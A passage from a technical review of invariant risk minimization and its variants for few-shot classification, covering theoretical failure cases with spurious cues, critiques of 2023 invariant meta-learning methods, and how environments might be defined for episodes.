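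A short calculation explains this failure. Suppose each cue predicts a label. In both environments, the cues agree on 74% of images, and when they agree they are right 97% of the time. When they disagree, each label is equally likely if the model ignores which cue predicted which label. The number of cues that predict a given label therefore has exactly the same relation to the true label in both environments, although neither cue does alone.

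A model that follows the two cues when they agree and the digit when they disagree satisfies the IRM constraint. It is also the best model for the pooled data, so the constraint does not discourage it. With both cues reversed, it would be right 14.5% of the time, close to the 13.4% that Bae and colleagues measured.

Meta-learned IRM scored 54.5% on this test, far better than 13.4% but barely better than guessing. It scored only 58.1% when both cues were 90% reliable, so it seems to have avoided the cues without learning much about the digits. Bae and colleagues describe their method as closer than IRMv1 to the original constrained problem, but an exact solution of that problem would have used the cues here.

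Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, the label determines the average of some invariant features and of d_e environmental features. The relation between the label and the environmental features changes from one environment to the next. If the encoder is linear, the number of environments is *E* and each has unlimited data, then:

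- if E > d_e, the solution to the IRM problem uses only invariant features, apart from some degenerate cases
- if E ≤ d_e and the environments are sufficiently different, some solution that satisfies the constraint uses environmental features and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor

The vote count is a solution of the second kind, with two cues and two environments. Each further environment rules out one more combination of cues. Photographs contain so many attributes that a handful of environments would probably be too few, even if most of the attributes overlap or hardly matter.

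Arjovsky and colleagues had already called their linear theorem pessimistic, because the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the encoder, but they reported that two were often enough in their experiments. Two were enough for Colored MNIST, but that dataset has only one spurious cue, colour.

For nonlinear encoders, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the environmental features on nearly all the training data but uses them on images unlike any in training. Its penalty is so small that IRMv1 could easily fail to rule it out, yet it misclassifies almost every image in a sufficiently different environment where the cues are reversed. The construction proves only that such a predictor exists, and gradient descent may not find it, but it is still a concern for few-shot learning because novel classes often come with unfamiliar backgrounds.

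More recently, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, asked how much data invariant learning needs. Suppose that the encoder has *d* features, that *k* directions among them are invariant, and that each environment supplies *n* examples. Under certain conditions, including sufficiently diverse environments, the smallest achievable squared error in finding those directions is proportional to

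$$\frac{k(d-k)}{n\,E}$$

More environments can make up for fewer examples in each. When the environments differ in how the label affects the features, the number of examples needed to recover the invariant features is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how different the environments are, so halving γ quadruples the number required. Zhou and colleagues also give a conditional proof that, in some cases, the data are enough to identify the invariant features but no fast algorithm can find them.

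### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

IRMv1 can accept a non-invariant predictor even with one cue and unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues showed this with a simplified Colored MNIST in which the digit and the colour are each +1 or −1. The digit disagrees with the label in 10% of images, and the colour disagrees with it in 20% of images in one environment and 25% in the other.

Let *a* be the prediction when digit and colour are both +1, and *b* the prediction when the digit is +1 and the colour −1. The other two predictions are the negatives of these. An invariant predictor ignores colour, so a = b, and the best such value under squared loss is 0.8. IRMv1 requires only that scaling all the predictions together would not help. If colour disagrees with the label in a share β of images, this condition is

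$$a(0.9-\beta)+b(\beta-0.1) = a^2(0.9-0.8\beta)+b^2(0.1+0.8\beta)$$

The values a = 0.956 and b = 0.294 also satisfy the condition. Both sides of the condition are linear in β, so a pair that satisfies it for two values of β satisfies it for all of them. Adding more environments therefore cannot rule out this predictor. With a very large λ, IRMv1 selects this predictor over the invariant one because its training loss is lower.

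| Predictor | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, colour wrong in 90% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant predictor | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

In this example, increasing λ makes the model depend more on colour, and IRMv1 has a higher test loss than ordinary training. But the practical harm is limited, because all three predictors choose the label indicated by the digit, which is right 90% of the time, and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these proportions, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss.

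IRMv1 could favour a different predictor with different training environments. It favours the invariant one if the average β across environments is between 0.29 and 0.71. This range includes the case where colour is uninformative on average, as in balanced query sets.

### Two methods for few-shot tasks

Two papers from 2023 by the same four researchers apply these ideas to ordinary few-shot classification. Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Meta Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add a penalty to MAML's outer loop. Let g_j be the gradient of the query loss for task *j*, and ḡ the average gradient over *n* tasks. The penalised loss is then

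$$L_{\text{query}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|g_j-\bar g\|^2$$

The sum measures how much the tasks differ in the direction they would move the starting parameters. The update printed in the paper subtracts the value of this penalty, rather than its gradient, from the parameters. That would shift every parameter by the same amount and not reduce the differences between tasks, so it is probably a misprint.

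The shape and colour example shows when such a penalty could help. Suppose colour keeps its pairing in 80% of queries in half of the tasks, and in all queries in the other half. The average is 90%, so without a penalty the best a_c² is 1.57, and the model misclassifies queries where the pairing is reversed. If the penalty applies to the gradient with respect to a_c, the best a_c² falls below 1 at λ ≈ 2.5, and the model then classifies every query correctly. At λ ≈ 19, the model stops using colour altogether.

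But if colour keeps its pairing in exactly 90% of the queries in every task, all the gradients are equal, so the penalty is zero and a_c² stays at 1.57. Gradient variance therefore detects a cue whose reliability differs between tasks, but not one that is equally misleading in all of them.

Penalising gradients that vary across tasks also penalises legitimate differences between those tasks. A feature that represents beaks matters in a task with birds but not in one with vases and bowls, so its gradients will vary too. This problem does not arise in Colored MNIST, because every environment has the same two classes.

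The formula for the query loss has a related problem. It scores the network adapted to task *i* on task *j*, much as meta-learned IRM does with environments. If the first output means "bird" in one task and "vase" in the other, there is no reason to expect that adapting to the first task will help the network do well on the second. The paper does not explain how the outputs of different tasks correspond.

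Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Meta Learning for Image based tasks*, start from IRM and describe a regularisation penalty, but the final update they print contains none:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta\sum_e L_{\text{query}}^e$$

This only sums the query losses over environments, which is ordinary training on pooled data. The environments used in the experiments are not specified.

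The next table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy, as a percentage, for a four-layer encoder. CUB contains bird species, and SUN contains scenes. An arrow means that the base classes come from the first dataset and the novel classes from the second.

| Method | miniImageNet | miniImageNet → CUB | miniImageNet → SUN | CUB → miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 60.90 | 53.01 | 59.08 | 41.58 |
| Prototypical network | 65.56 | 54.36 | 66.21 | 38.73 |
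| Invariant Meta Learning | 67.21 | 57.34 | 69.15 | 44.17 |
| Robust Meta Learning | 66.93 | 56.78 | 68.53 | 43.79 |

Both methods beat MAML in every column, but the pattern of gains does not suggest that invariance is the reason. Invariant Meta Learning gains 6.3 points over MAML on miniImageNet, where the dataset does not change, but less on CUB (4.3) and more on SUN (10.1). Robust Meta Learning is never more than 0.7 points behind it. If the printed updates match what the researchers ran, the variance penalty contributes very little, and most of the gain must come from something the two methods share.

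Some of the baselines may also be undertrained. In the same comparison, plain fine-tuning scores only 32.09% on five-shot miniImageNet, although Chen et al. and Dhillon et al. found it to be a strong method.

Moving from miniImageNet to CUB changes the whole dataset but doesn't change how classes and backgrounds are paired within an episode. A model could therefore gain four points on CUB and still rely on background, for example by classifying every animal on a branch as a bird. SpurAudio would be a more suitable test because it changes only the background. Besides its ordinary mismatched episodes, it has a harder set in which the queries more often have backgrounds that accompanied other classes in the support set. Abu Ayoub and colleagues found that accuracy fell further on this set than on the ordinary mismatched episodes.

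*RotoGBML* (2023) also tries to make the gradients of different tasks agree in size and direction, and adds a module meant to extract invariant causal features. It justifies this partly on the grounds that tasks with different classes cannot come from the same distribution. That seems too strong, because two tasks can contain different classes and still be random draws from the same large pool. The distribution changes only if the tasks arise in a different way, such as from a new camera or a new country.

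### Environments when every episode has new classes

The evidence for IRM is strongest when researchers design the environments around a known cue. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRMv1 on text with a frozen language encoder and a trainable linear head. They created three kinds of shortcut in each of three datasets, for instance by inserting words that matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine cases when the shortcut was reversed in testing, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points when the shortcut still held.

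Earlier results with naturally occurring environments were much weaker. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a large benchmark of natural shifts in which IRM had no consistent advantage. They also cite a study of language inference in which IRM helped little when the environments were text genres, but more when they differed in a known bias. Training a head on a frozen encoder resembles ANIL's inner loop, but these heads were trained on tens of thousands of examples.

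Few-shot learning adds a further problem because IRM assumes the same labels in every environment. *Against All Likelihood* (2026), which defends the objective, argues that the invariant predictor is also the causal one. Its example has a single outcome, one variable that causes it, and others whose relation to it changes between environments. Episodes have no such common outcome. If each episode counts as an environment and assigns its labels at random, no single classifier can be the best for all of them.

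A more natural approach is to let each episode have its own classifier but require it to work in several environments. For episode *i*, the constraint would be

$$w_i\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_i^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every environment } e$$

An environment could be a country, a camera or a type of background, as long as every class in the episode appears in each one. If the environments were two countries, the encoder would have to produce features for which the same bird and squirrel classifier is best in both. Drawing the support set from one environment and the query set from another would be a direct few-shot counterpart to meta-learned IRM. Neither of the 2023 methods does this. MetaCoCo's context labels and SpurAudio's four backgrounds per class could define the environments.

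Many datasets have no environment labels. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method that learns how much weight to give each example in several inferred environments. This avoids labelling by hand, but the inferred environments still have to differ in how reliably the shortcut cue predicts the label.

The penalty is hard to estimate within an episode because an episode contains few images. For the pooled colour rule on Colored MNIST, the derivative in the first environment is 0.087. Its standard error is 0.004 when estimated from 25,000 images, but 0.22 when estimated from ten, as in a 2-way 5-shot support set, so even the sign is unreliable. Squaring a noisy estimate also makes the average penalty too large, even for a perfectly invariant rule. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by multiplying estimates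 from two separate batches of the same environment, but a one-shot support set has only one image per class to split between the batches.

If the environments, such as two countries, were the same in every episode, estimates could be averaged across many episodes. Averaging would work for a cue that recurs across episodes, but not for one that separates the classes by chance in a single support set.

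Noise can also eliminate the invariant solution. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which IRM learns the correct predictor and changed their proportions by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. Under the strict form of the IRMv1 condition, the only remaining solution was to predict zero for every image. A moderate λ makes the condition less strict, but λ must then again be chosen somehow.

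In a support set where every bird is on a branch and every squirrel on a lawn, the background separates the classes perfectly. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that IRM can fail when a spurious cue does this in every training environment. In one example, the cue is −1 or +1 in the first environment and −0.5 or +0.5 in the second. Its sign always gives the correct label, so the same classifier is best in both environments. If the cue is reversed in the test, that classifier gets everything wrong. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, likewise found that IRM can do much worse when the cue is strongly correlated with the label.

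Deng and Jia's remedy works even with a single environment, but it requires counterfactual inference, or reasoning about what would happen if a feature were different. For the bird, this might mean asking whether it would still be a bird if it were on a lawn. Swapping backgrounds, as AutoBackSwap does, provides much the same information.

An invariance penalty on the encoder may also remove features that other episodes need. If the base classes are mostly cars and household objects, colour will look unstable, and an encoder that discards it will do badly on novel bird classes that differ in plumage colour. Grunenwald and colleagues met a mild form of this problem with actors' names, which can be a shortcut but also carry real information about a film, and found that such features require careful tuning of the penalty's strength. Tuning is harder for a few-shot encoder, because one penalty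 strength has to suit classes the encoder has not yet seen.
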